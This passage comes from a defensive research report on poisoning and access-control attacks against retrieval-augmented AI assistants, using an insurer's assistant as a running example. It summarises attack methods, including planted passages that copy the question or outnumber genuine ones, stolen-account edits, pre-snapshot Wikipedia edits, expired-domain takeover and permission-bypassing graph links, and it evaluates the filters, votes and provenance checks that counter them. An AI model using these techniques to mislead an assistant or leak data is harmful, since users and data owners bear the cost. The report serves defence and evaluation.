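The study has clear limits, most of which Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge. It covers four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 test questions for each, one retriever and no reranker. Other poisoning studies often use millions of passages. In three of the corpora, Kumar and Sahaym generated the poison from published templates. They also wrote their own versions of most of the filters, including RAGuard. They propose two signs that a test is too easy, based on how often the poison contains the exact question and how far its length differs from that of clean documents. For individual filters, these signs pointed the wrong way in 40 of 90 cases. The RAGuard result is stronger evidence than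 the rest because it uses the attack's original texts and changes only one thing.

The same cues appear throughout the research. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used poisoned passages that contained the target question. Five others used passages with an unusual length or repeated text, and in one of those, word count alone detected the poison with an AUROC of 0.999. Six did not publish enough detail to show whether their poison had such cues. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate for the deployed setting, so readers can't tell how much clean material the defence removes.

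*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found similar problems. Most papers used general question sets and attacks not adapted to the defence. In the group that includes defences against poisoning, at least 94% of papers reported a net improvement, but the tests were too easy for that figure to be very informative.

*GuardRAG* (October 2026), a newer filter, reports removing at least 95% of poisoned passages on average and at most 10% of clean ones. Most papers don't report both rates. However, one of the two main attacks used to test GuardRAG appears to be black-box PoisonedRAG, which copies the question into each poisoned text. The filter removed every text from that attack on two of the three question sets. A test with the copied question deleted would show how much this result depends on the copy.

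### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose the insurer's index holds 100,000 passages, 50 of them poisoned, and the insurer checks every passage with a filter that has RAGuard's original rates.

| | Passages | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 50 | about 40 | about 10 |
| Clean | 99,950 | about 6,500 | about 93,450 |

Only 0.6% of the removed passages are poisoned, so an employee who reviewed them would read about 160 clean passages for each poisoned one. At the rates for poisoned passages that lack the copied question, the filter would catch 12 poisoned passages and remove 6,100 clean ones, or more than 500 clean passages for each poisoned one. The filter isn't unusually bad, but clean passages outnumber poisoned ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate on clean passages removes far more of them than poisoned ones.

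This example is only an illustration, because Kumar and Sahaym measured the rates on the ten passages retrieved for a question, and the rates for a whole index could differ. When all ten passages retrieved for a question are clean, the filter removes at least one of them 49% of the time (1 − 0.935¹⁰, assuming it judges each passage independently). Losing one passage in ten usually does little harm, unless it was the only one with the answer.

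If five of the ten passages are planted, the filter lets about one through on average and catches all five only 35% of the time (0.809⁵). In the PoisonedRAG experiments, one planted passage among five was still enough for the attack to succeed about half the time.

### What attack success rates hide

A defence can stop some attacks and cause others to succeed. Dahal and Xiong looked for this by saving four answers to each question, from clean and poisoned passages, each with and without the defence. For the poisoned passages they calculated

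net reduction = prevented − introduced

where "prevented" counts the questions on which the false answer disappeared when they turned the defence on, and "introduced" counts those on which it appeared.

With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, the attack success rate measured by word matching was 60% with or without TrustRAG, which appeared to prevent 20 false answers and introduce 20 others. When the researchers read those 40 answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 supposed introductions, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

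The scoring method can even change which defence looks best. These are the results for 100 Natural Questions with one planted passage each:

| Defence | Answers containing the false claim | Answers endorsing it, as judged by a second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |
| Keyword voting, adapted from RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

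Keyword voting does slightly better than TrustRAG when measured by word matching, but TrustRAG does much better when measured by the judge. Warning the model about unreliable evidence made results worse on both measures. The increase in word matches on this question set could be chance, but on HotpotQA the warning raised endorsements from 35 to 61. Operators therefore can't assume that adding such a warning to the system's instructions helps.

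TrustRAG may achieve its low figure partly by giving vague answers instead of false ones. On 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack, the judge gave no definite verdict on whether TrustRAG's answer was correct in 147 cases, compared with 80 for the undefended system. The judge is also imperfect. When both it and a human gave a definite verdict on whether an answer endorsed the false claim, they agreed 64 times out of 69, but the judge gave no definite verdict on another 26 answers.

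Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that check how the retriever's similarity scores are spread across the passages and stop the system from answering if the pattern looks odd. On HotpotQA, two of these detectors stopped 59 of 60 false answers with one planted passage, but none of 96 with five. A single planted passage probably stands out because it scores far above the rest, while five leave no ordinary scores for comparison.

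Clustering filters have the opposite weakness, since they need several similar texts to find anything. An attacker can choose how many texts to plant, so an operator who relies on one of these methods leaves the other option open. Running both would cover more attacks, but the system would also lose the clean passages that either method wrongly rejects. (The experiments used adapted versions of the defences and mainly a small model, Llama 3 8B, so the rates may not carry over to the original defences or to current models.)

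### Answering from each passage alone

Voting doesn't require identifying which passages are poisoned. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which gives the model one passage at a time. With ten passages, the model produces ten answers, so a planted passage can affect only one of them.

For a multiple-choice question, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose seven of ten passages lead to "covered", two to "not covered" and one to no answer. In the worst case, each planted passage replaces a genuine one that supported "covered" and adds a vote for "not covered".

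| Planted passages | Covered | Not covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Covered |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Covered |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Covered |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Not covered |

Each planted passage narrows the lead by two, so the result is safe from c planted passages if

winner's votes − runner-up's votes > 2c

Here the lead is five, which is more than 2 × 2 but less than 2 × 3. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if he knows exactly how the defence works. None of the filters described above comes with this guarantee, because an attacker can always try a new wording.

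Open answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps those that reach a minimum count. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords, without access to the passages. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set the minimum at

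μ = min(0.2 · n, 3)

where n is the number of passages that gave an answer at all. Suppose a handler asks for the claims phone number, and seven passages give the real one while a planted email gives a fraudster's. Then n = 8 and μ = 1.6. The fraudster's number has a count of one, so it is dropped.

The protection disappears when few passages are relevant. If only four genuine passages and the planted one give a number, then n = 5 and μ = 1, so the fraudster's number survives and the model receives both numbers. This happens with many questions because the retriever often finds fewer than three relevant passages.

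A second version of RobustRAG combines the answers while the model is writing. It gives the model each passage separately and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so no single passage can add more than 1 to a token's total. If the leading token is not far enough ahead, RobustRAG can use the token the model would have chosen with no passages at all. This version keeps more detail in long answers, but the operator needs access to the model's token probabilities.

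### How much the guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues measure certified accuracy, the share of questions for which they can prove that the answer stays correct whatever an attacker puts in one of the ten passages. They tested 100 questions from each set, with passages from Google Search. On questions about recent news, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% for multiple choice and 31% to 38% for open answers. These are some of the results for the multiple-choice vote and the keyword version:

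| Questions | Model | Correct with no defence or attack | Correct with voting and no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice | Llama 2 7B | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News, open answer | Mistral 7B | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| News, open answer | Llama 2 7B | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 2 7B | 57% | 56% | 31% |

Certified accuracy is a minimum, and keyword voting did better than that against real attacks. With Mistral on the open news questions, a planted instruction cut the undefended system's accuracy to 5%, while keyword voting still answered 72% correctly. Its certified accuracy was much lower, at 38%, because the proof has to cover every possible attack.

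In these tests, voting reduced accuracy only slightly on short answers but lowered the quality of long ones more. When Mistral wrote short biographies, a judge's score out of 100 fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with keyword voting, and to 71.2 with token voting set to favor quality. Voting also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary answering.

Isolating passages is a problem when an answer depends on several of them. If one wiki page says that burst pipes are covered and another says that cover stops when a house has been empty for 60 days, neither page alone answers a question about a burst pipe in an empty house. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones. The operator can also put several passages in each group. In one test, groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy. However, ten passages then make only four groups, and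 the guarantee covers fewer questions.

Voting should remove most of CorruptRAG's advantage, because the attack works by discrediting the other passages, and with voting the model reads each passage separately. But this also weakens legitimate corrections. If four older pages contradict the one that announces a new policy, the old policy wins by four votes to one. An operator who uses voting therefore has to remove outdated pages promptly.

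### Choosing the largest set that agrees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, try to keep the protection of voting without reducing the passages to keywords. The model again answers from each document alone, and their system drops documents that don't address the question. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and gives that whole set to the first model for the final answer.

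Suppose five documents remain, and document 4 contradicts all the others while 3 and 5 contradict each other. The largest consistent sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The system picks {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks higher than document 5 in the search results. With ten documents there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets to check. For longer lists, the system draws small random samples that favour high-ranked documents, answers the question from each sample, and compares those answers instead.

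With GPT-4o-mini, ten documents per question and an instruction planted in one of them, accuracy on Natural Questions was:

| Method | No attack | Attack in the highest-ranked document | Attack in the lowest-ranked document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG was almost as accurate as the undefended system. Its improvement over RobustRAG was larger for biographies, where it scored 80.1 without an attack, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81 for the undefended system.

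RobustRAG also lost more accuracy in these tests than its own paper suggested. Across two sets of short questions and three models, accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points in five of the six combinations and rose by one point in the other. Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their comparison used newer models and, on Natural Questions, a larger sample, so an operator should probably plan for a loss of 6 to 10 points.

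ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. It covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents, and it ensures only that the chance of selecting a planted document shrinks as the number of documents grows. It also depends on the model that detects contradictions. With eight honest documents out of ten, the guarantee holds only if that model wrongly marks two honest answers as contradictory less than 6.25% of the time. With 40 honest documents out of 50, the limit falls to 1.25%, so using more documents strengthens the guarantee but also makes its conditions harder to meet.

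Preferring high-ranked documents also suits some sources better than others. Shen and colleagues designed this approach for web search, where companies have fought ranking manipulation for decades and an attacker may find it easier to reach tenth place than first. In the insurer's mailbox, rank reflects only how closely the text matches the question. A planted email that copies the question would therefore rank at the top, and favouring high-ranked documents could help the attacker.

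### When most of the passages are planted

All voting methods need the useful genuine passages to outnumber the planted ones. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when an attacker controls five passages out of ten. Xiang and colleagues consider that unlikely in web search, where one attacker would have to place several pages near the top. It is much easier in a private corpus that outsiders can write to, such as an email inbox, where anyone can send five messages. PoisonedRAG's planted texts took nearly all of the top five places on Natural Questions.

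Dahal and Xiong tested their version of keyword voting with five planted passages for each question and a system that reads five. On the 79 HotpotQA questions for which the judge gave a definite verdict on both keyword voting and TrustRAG, the system endorsed the false claim 71% of the time with keyword voting and 10% with TrustRAG. Keyword voting worked as designed, but nearly all the votes came from planted passages.

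Looking for contradictions fails in a similar way. When Kumar and Sahaym ran their own version of ReliabilityRAG's selection step on sets of five planted and five clean passages, it kept 93.5% of the planted ones and removed 45.8% of the clean ones. The planted passages all support the same claim, so they easily form the largest set that agrees. Half the passages were planted, well above the one-fifth that ReliabilityRAG's guarantee covers, but an operator can't tell from the passages alone whether an attack is within that limit.

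Xiang and colleagues suggest reducing the number of planted passages before the vote, which a filter could do. Suppose the system retrieves five planted and five clean passages, all of them relevant. At RAGuard's original rates, about one planted passage and 4.7 clean ones would remain, and the genuine answer would usually win. If the planted passages did not copy the question, 3.8 of them would remain against 4.7 clean ones, and a single irrelevant clean passage could change the result. Filtering before the vote therefore fails under much the same conditions as filtering alone.

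Counting sources instead of passages would make a vote harder to rig. Five emails from one sender would then count as one vote, but the system would need a reliable record of who wrote each passage.

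## What do provenance checks establish, and what do they miss?

Provenance records such as hashes, signatures and ingestion logs can show who supplied each passage, which a vote by source requires, and whether anyone has changed the passage since it entered the corpus. They can't show whether the passage is true, which the insurer also needs to know before it relies on a page about burst pipes.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so comparing hashes reveals any edit. A digital signature shows who vouched for the text. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Neither a hash nor a signature depends on what the text means, so "burst pipes are covered" and "burst pipes are excluded" are equally easy to hash and sign.

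### One page and its record

*RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) describes a system that writes a signed record for every passage as it enters the corpus. The record contains the passage's address, the party that supplied it, its hash, the time and the verdicts of any detectors. The table below adds some fields that the insurer would want, and shows the records for the insurer's page on burst pipes before and after an edit. All the values are invented.

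| Field | Version from March | Version from November |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Policy wiki, a claims manager's account | Policy wiki, a contractor's account |
| How the wiki authenticated the writer | Password and phone code | Password only |
| Hash (shortened) | 7c1e… | e09b… |
| Time | March 3, 2026, 10:14 | November 9, 2026, 23:52 |
| Approver | Head of home claims | None |
| Permission label | All claims staff | All claims staff |
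| Expiry | March 3, 2027 | March 3, 2027 |

Suppose a thief with the contractor's password made the November edit, changing "covers" to "excludes". The new text doesn't match the March hash, but neither would any legitimate edit, so the ingestion software correctly writes and signs a new record, and every later check succeeds. The only warnings are the weak login and the missing approver. They help only if the insurer keeps unapproved edits out of the index, but its current rules let edits go live at once. Changing that rule would also delay genuine corrections, and the assistant would use the old version in the meantime.

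The record is much better at catching someone who changes the stored text without going through the wiki. The software has to confirm two things:

hash(current text) = hash in the record

verify(public key, record, signature) = valid

Kapelinski and Kreutz point out that a valid signature isn't enough, because a provenance record's signature remains valid when the record is copied onto a different passage. Only a check made just before the model reads the passage would catch changes an attacker makes after retrieval.

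These records take little computing time or storage. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's tests, each signature took about 56 microseconds and each record took up 575 bytes. For the insurer's 100,000 passages, that comes to about six seconds and 57.5 megabytes. But the system assumes that the operator is honest and keeps the private key safe, since anyone with the key can sign anything.

Kapelinski and Kreutz report that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends tracking where data came from, validating unverified sources and keeping versions of datasets. Software can do the tracking and versioning, but validation is harder because it usually takes someone who knows the subject.

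### Designs that build in provenance

Few researchers work on defending this part of the pipeline. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, which covers papers up to April 2026, 42 of 64 attack papers focus on it, but only 4 of 56 defence papers do. Two of those four, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, trace poisoned text after it has caused harm, so only D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers aim to prevent the harm. The survey counts each paper only once, so the four exclude defences that use provenance in a secondary role. The survey's conclusion still seems right that content filters have little to detect in fluent poisoned text that fits the corpus, so defenders need other evidence, such as provenance.

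*D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single operator with communities of experts, each with a database on one subject. A member proposes a document with its sources, and the other members compare the document against those sources and vote. If at least 70% approve, the document enters the database. The community then writes hashes of the document and its sources to a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that no single member can rewrite it. Encryption hides the votes and the proposer's name.

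D-RAG does try to establish whether a document is true, but it relies on expert opinion to decide. Andersen and colleagues name finding a sounder basis as a main problem for future work. The voting threshold can also help an attacker. In a community of 100, an attacker needs 70 votes to admit a false document but only 31 to block a correction. Because the proposer is anonymous, the record shows that some member supplied a document but not which one, so the community couldn't look up what else a dishonest member had proposed.

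The paper lists malicious users, colluding members and insiders among its adversaries, but none of its experiments includes an attack. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rank documents by relevance to six questions about aerodynamics and timed the system. Retrieving, ranking and recording took two to five minutes with 20 to 100 participants working one after another. The cryptography for proposing and voting took less than 0.6 seconds, not counting the time an expert would need to read the document. These results suggest the voting is practical but provide no evidence that it stops poisoning.

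Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, a talk transcript, describes a method that gives each passage a cryptographic code when it enters the system. An operator can then trace an answer back to its passages, and the system can decline to answer if someone has tampered with one. The speaker acknowledges that this catches only changes made after a passage receives its code. PoisonedRAG and most of its successors plant text that is already false when it enters the system, so their passages would get valid codes. The speaker hopes to stop 58% to 60% of attacks, but the talk describes no test that supports this figure.

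*Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) specifies a similar design for regulated industries, in which each answer comes with a signed receipt that an auditor can check. Le Ray wrote the specification to prepare for an evaluation, so it isn't evidence that the design works. A receipt could still help the insurer in a dispute by proving which version of the policy page the assistant had received, even if that version was wrong.

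RAGShield attaches signed statements of origin to documents, favours trusted sources during retrieval and flags contradictions between sources. According to Kapelinski and Kreutz's summary, the first version of the RAGShield paper reported that no attacks succeeded across five types of attacker, but that 17.5% did when an insider edited a document in place. An insider's edit comes from a valid account, so checking its origin does not expose it. These figures are weak evidence, because Kapelinski and Kreutz found no released code to test and the current version of the paper addresses a different problem.

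### Weighting sources by their reliability

A system that can identify its sources can give some more weight than others. RA-RAG, a 2025 method that Xu and colleagues class as a retrieval defence, weights sources by their estimated credibility. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) apply reliability scores to a network of independent data owners, whose data varies widely in quality, in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*. Storing the scores on a blockchain makes them hard to change secretly, but it can't show that they are accurate.

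A simple weighted vote shows how this works and how it can fail. If a source is right with probability r, its vote gets the weight

w = ln( r / (1 − r) )

Weighting each source by the natural log of its odds of being right, then choosing the answer with the greatest total weight, is the best method when a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and the sources make mistakes independently. Suppose the wiki is right 95% of the time and an unknown email sender is right 60% of the time. The wiki's weight is ln 19 = 2.94 and the sender's is ln 1.5 = 0.405. The wiki therefore has more weight than seven such senders combined (2.84), but less than eight (3.24).

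One person can easily open eight email accounts, and the formula would count messages from them as eight independent pieces of evidence. Kumar and Sahaym leave false identities to whoever issues the identities. That is reasonable for company logins, which the insurer controls, but not for email addresses.

The insurer could start every new sender at r = 0.5, which gives a weight of zero however many accounts the attacker opens. He would then have to earn trust. A common estimate of reliability is

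r = (times right + 1) / (times right + times wrong + 2)

A sender with no history gets an estimate of 1/2. After 20 accurate emails about routine matters, the estimate rises to 21/22, and the weight becomes ln 21 = 3.04. Even if the sender's next email were false, it would outweigh the wiki. An attacker who steals an account doesn't have to build this history, because he inherits the owner's.

Tests of source weighting can easily overstate how well it works. If researchers give poisoned passages a separate source label, the system only has to learn which label is bad, and a perfect score doesn't show that it can handle real provenance. Kumar and Sahaym built a source-trust adjustment into their own filter but state that it is "not a detection result". A better test would put some of the poison under labels that also supply many honest pages, as would happen if an attacker stole a wiki account.

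### When the record is accurate and the document is false

Provenance checks don't catch honest mistakes. If an employee misreads the policy and the head of claims approves the page, every field in the provenance record is accurate but the assistant still gives the wrong answer. Kumar and Sahaym exclude fluent falsehoods with legitimate provenance from the scope of their study. An expiry date helps with pages that were once correct because it forces a review, but if a page becomes wrong the day after its review, the error can remain until the next one.

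On a public wiki, the edit history shows which account changed a page, but someone may have created that account the same morning. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite work by Carlini and colleagues on an attack in which someone edits a Wikipedia page shortly before a scheduled snapshot copies it. Volunteers may correct the page within minutes, but the snapshot still contains the false version. If an operator loads that snapshot into its corpus, the false text will pass hash checks for months because nobody has altered it since.

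Most web pages have no signature from their writer. The insurer can record the domain, the time and a hash of the copy it fetched, and a secure connection confirms that the copy came from that domain. None of this identifies who wrote a customer review on the page. The domain may also have a new owner. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 worth of expired domains would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of each of two public image datasets used for training. An index that refreshes its pages from old addresses has the same weakness, and the name in the source field would stay the same. The insurer could refuse every unsigned page, but that would exclude most of the web.

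### Tracing a bad answer

When someone notices a wrong answer, the operator has to find the passages that caused it. RAGForensics retrieves the candidate passages again and has a language model judge whether each one is poisoned, with a reported accuracy above 97%. RAGOrigin scores each passage on its rank, its relevance to the question and its influence on the answer, then uses the scores to separate poisoned passages from clean ones. An operator can use either method without having kept records from ingestion.

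Kapelinski and Kreutz ran RAGForensics and RAGOrigin on the same 1,000 passages, half of them poisoned, using a small model, Qwen2.5 3B. RAGForensics found 96% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones, taking 1.7 seconds per passage. RAGOrigin found nearly all of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, taking 0.06 seconds per passage.

RAGOrigin's near-perfect result may depend on an easy cue. In RAGOrigin's released data, which this comparison also used, Kumar and Sahaym found the target question in all 500 poisoned texts and none of the 9,500 clean ones, so a simple search for the question would have separated them just as well.

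Influence is also hard to measure when several passages support the same answer. One approach is to remove a passage d and see how much less likely the answer becomes:

influence(d) = ln P(answer | all passages) − ln P(answer | all passages except d)

If a single planted passage is responsible for an answer, removing it might lower the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.10. The passage's influence, measured as the natural log of the ratio of these probabilities, is ln 9, or about 2.2. If five planted passages all support the answer, removing one might lower the probability only from 0.99 to 0.90, an influence of about 0.1. Each passage looks nearly harmless, although together they caused the answer. An investigator may therefore have to remove passages in groups.

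An answer's own citations don't reliably show which sources shaped it. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that a cited source may not have influenced the answer, and an attacker can suppress citations, as researchers did in EchoLeak.

An operator with ingestion records can look up the source of a suspect passage by its hash. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's test, this took about 79 microseconds, needed no language model, and returned the source of 495 of the 500 poisoned passages. The other five had exactly the same text as passages recorded under another source, so the system did not name a source for them.

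The lookup fails if the investigator's copy differs from the stored passage by even one character. When the researchers randomly rewrote 30% of the suspect passages, the share they could trace fell to 69%. When they rewrote half, it fell to 50%. These results are close to 0.99 × (1 − p), where p is the share rewritten, because every rewritten passage gets a new hash. Copying the text from a screen or downloading the page again can cause the same problem. Kapelinski and Kreutz therefore recommend logging the identifiers of the passages retrieved for each answer, so that an investigator can read the stored text.

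### Removing the poison and its copies

Once the operator has identified a bad source, provenance records let the operator remove everything that source supplied. Kapelinski and Kreutz tested this on 206 documents that mixed 672 clean passages with 618 planted ones. Deleting by source removed only the planted passages, while deleting whole documents removed all the clean ones too.

That result follows from the test's setup. The original data didn't record who had supplied each passage, so the researchers gave all the planted passages one attacker's identity and the clean ones other identities. The test shows that the deletion works, but not that real sources can be separated this cleanly. The contractor's account at the insurer may also have written two years of legitimate pages. In that case the time field is more useful, because the insurer can remove only what the account wrote after the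 theft and restore the earlier versions.

Deleting by source also increases the damage from a false positive. If a tracing method wrongly flags one genuine page and the source field says only "policy wiki", an automatic rule would delete the entire wiki. Someone should confirm that the source is compromised before anything is deleted. Speeding up the deletion itself would save little time, since finding and removing 100 passages from a corpus of 4.4 million took 43 microseconds with an index of sources and about a fifth of a second without one.

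Copies may remain elsewhere. Kapelinski and Kreutz leave caches to the platform that runs the RAG system, so removing a source from the corpus doesn't automatically clear them. The insurer would have several places to check:

| Place | What may remain | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Embeddings that the software has only marked as deleted | Rebuild the index |
| Caches | Stored passages and ready-made answers | Delete entries linked to the removed passages |
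| Assistant's memory | Notes that repeat the false claim | Review notes from sessions that retrieved the page |
| Tickets, emails and other wiki pages | Text that the assistant or a handler copied | Correct each one by hand |

The leftover embeddings are mainly a privacy risk. Liu and colleagues cite a study of HNSW, a type of index that links each embedding to its neighbours. In that study, embeddings marked as deleted stayed in the index until the operator rebuilt it, and an attacker with access to them could partly reconstruct the original text. Changing the encryption keys periodically reduced this recovery to zero on the study's measure. In a test on clinical notes, the attack barely worked even without protection, so a low score there is little evidence that the defence works.

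Memory notes and tickets are harder to clean up because they usually don't record which passage they came from. A search for the page's hash won't find a note that paraphrases it. If the assistant attached the identifiers of the passages in its context to everything it wrote, the insurer could trace the poisoned page to each note, ticket and email. This would also flag text that the page had not affected, since a passage can be in the context without influencing the result.

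The insurer could use the same log to find the answers that need correcting. If handlers asked about burst pipes 40 times a day and the insurer found the November edit after ten days, it would have up to 400 answers to review. Some customers may already have paid for repairs that their policy covers.

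## How should access to documents and tools be scoped?

Cleaning up after a poisoned page is slow, so it helps to limit the possible damage beforehand. Access scoping does this by restricting which documents the system may retrieve and which actions it may take for a given user and task. Ordinary software enforces these limits outside the model, so they hold even when a planted document has misled the model.

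### Checking permissions before or after the search

A retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question, regardless of who is asking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a claims officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. The retrieval system has to enforce this restriction. It can check her permissions before the search, so that the retriever considers only passages she may read, or it can search everything and remove the forbidden passages from the results.

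Suppose a handler may read a share a of the corpus, and permission has nothing to do with relevance. If the system filters the top k afterwards, the average number of passages left is

k × a

With k = 10 and a = 2%, filtering after retrieval leaves an average of 0.2 passages. The model would receive no passages for about 82% of questions (0.98¹⁰), and the system would have to fetch about 500 passages to end up with ten. Filtering first gives the model ten passages every time. In practice, handlers ask mostly about their own claims, so late filtering would remove fewer passages than this, but colleagues' similar claims would still take up places in the top ten.

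Late filtering is also riskier, because the unauthorised text has already left the store and only the filter keeps it from the model. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Namboothiri in which a system of this type fetched unauthorised text for 86.1% of queries. This figure shows how often confidentiality depended on the filter, not how often users saw unauthorised text. In another study they cite, moving the check into the database reduced the share of probes that returned another customer's text from 80% to zero.

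A third study used row-level security, a database feature that withholds any row the user is not allowed to read. Leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, a difference of two queries that could be chance. A better reason to use row-level security is that the database applies the rule to every query, even if a programmer forgets to add a filter.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares three ways to enforce document permissions:

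| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata filtering | Each passage has a label listing its permitted readers, and the search skips passages the user may not read | A policy change can mean rewriting many labels | Adequate if the labels are reliable |
| Separate indexes | Each group's documents have their own index | Duplicate documents, and many combinations of groups | Strong for the most sensitive documents |
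| Filtering after the search | The search covers everything, and software drops what the user may not read | The store has already released the text | Insufficient alone |

If each group of readers has its own index, the number of indexes grows quickly. Five departments that can share documents in any combination form 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible groups. The book therefore uses metadata filtering for most documents, with a second filter after the search, and keeps separate indexes for restricted ones.

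*Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Tackman and colleagues, 2025) describes a small system for medical records, which Xu and colleagues call AC-RAG. It searches all the records, then looks up each result in a permissions database. The researchers tested it on 40 invented patient profiles, with a restricted user who could read only three. When that user asked about two patients' symptoms, the system described one patient's and withheld the other's. Answers scored 0.977 on average for relevance, compared with 0.962 when the model received all 40 profiles at once. The design therefore works on a small scale without making answers less relevant, but the researchers don't report a leak rate.

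AC-RAG's refusals may also leak patient information. The system told the restricted user to ask a colleague with fuller access about the other patient. If it gives this response only when a record exists, the refusal confirms that the person is a patient.

SENTINEL, a system by Nutakki, applies access policies during retrieval. According to Liu and colleagues, it reduced the exposure of unauthorised text to the model from 3.84% to 0.00%, and leaks of sensitive information in answers from 2.91% to 0.04%. It also blocked 98.6% of the testers' attacks. Retrieval probably didn't cause the remaining answer leaks, since the model was no longer receiving unauthorised text. Liu and colleagues caution that results this close to zero usually depend on accurate permission labels.

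Some systems ask a language model to judge whether a user's role permits an answer. *ARBITER* (2025) tests such a system, which checks both the question and the answer. It was right on 85% of 389 queries, and its F1 score was 0.89, below the 0.93 to 0.94 of a simple fixed filter. A different filter, meant to keep confidential questions from reaching an outside model, caught 99% of them at first but only 74% when the questions didn't name the project. An operator that already has explicit permissions should therefore use them.

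Permissions can even be part of the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform embeddings differently for each access policy, for example by rotating them. A rotation R preserves lengths and angles, so a question and a passage under the same policy keep their similarity:

(Rq) · (Rd) = q · d

A quarter turn moves the burst-pipe question from (3, 4, 0) to (−4, 3, 0) and the water-damage page from (4, 3, 0) to (−3, 4, 0). Their similarity is still 0.96. For a user under another policy, whose question stays at (3, 4, 0), the rotated page scores only 0.28. Even with that low score, the page could still reach the top k results if few others scored higher.

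### Stale permissions and deleted files

*Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (Microsoft, 2026) describes metadata filtering for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The software copies each document's permissions into the search index at ingestion and enforces them at every query. Permission changes take effect only when the index is next updated. If the insurer updated its index once a day, a handler who lost access to a file could still retrieve its text for 12 hours on average and 24 at most.

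A second permission check after the search can fix most of this. The system can look up live permissions for just the ten passages on its short list. This is the best reason to keep a late filter as well as an early one.

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how long Microsoft 365 Copilot kept answering from confidential text after they removed it. The delay was about 164 seconds when they deleted the whole document and about 183 seconds when they deleted only the confidential text. Copilot checked its answers for compliance before showing them, but didn't check whether the source still existed.

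Outdated permissions in a search index can turn a harmless mistake into a leak. Suppose a manager shares a confidential file with the wrong person and withdraws access a minute later, before anyone opens it. If Copilot has already indexed the file under the mistaken permission, that person can still get its contents by asking Copilot a question.

An attacker can also use the delay to hide. The researchers planted a false sales report and then deleted it. Copilot repeated the false figures for another 42 seconds and linked to the deleted file, so anyone who followed the link couldn't find out who wrote the report.

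These timings are from 2024 and may no longer be accurate for Copilot. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the problem to a trade-off that other systems share. Searching an index is much faster than checking every document afresh, but the index is always slightly out of date. A delay of a few minutes gives an attacker little time, but an index updated only overnight would leave the same weakness open for hours.

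### Shared stores and linked records

A service that keeps several customers' documents in one store depends on every passage having the right label. Liu and colleagues tested a system that treats unlabelled documents as open to everyone, with 12.5% of labels missing. The models copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. If the system instead treated unlabelled documents as closed, a missing label would hide a useful document until someone noticed.

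Correct labels don't help if part of the system fails to check them. Some systems search by embedding and then follow links in a knowledge graph to find related records. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows how this can bypass permissions. Suppose a claims handler asks about a burst-pipe claim that she is allowed to read. The claim names a repair firm, and the graph links that firm to a fraud investigation that only investigators are allowed to read. If the software checks permissions during the search but not when it follows links, the investigation file enters the model's context.

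Thornton measured how often this put at least one unauthorised item in the context:

| Collection | Embedding search alone | With links, no further check | With a check at every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents, four tenants | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 69.5% | 0% |
| US company filings | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |

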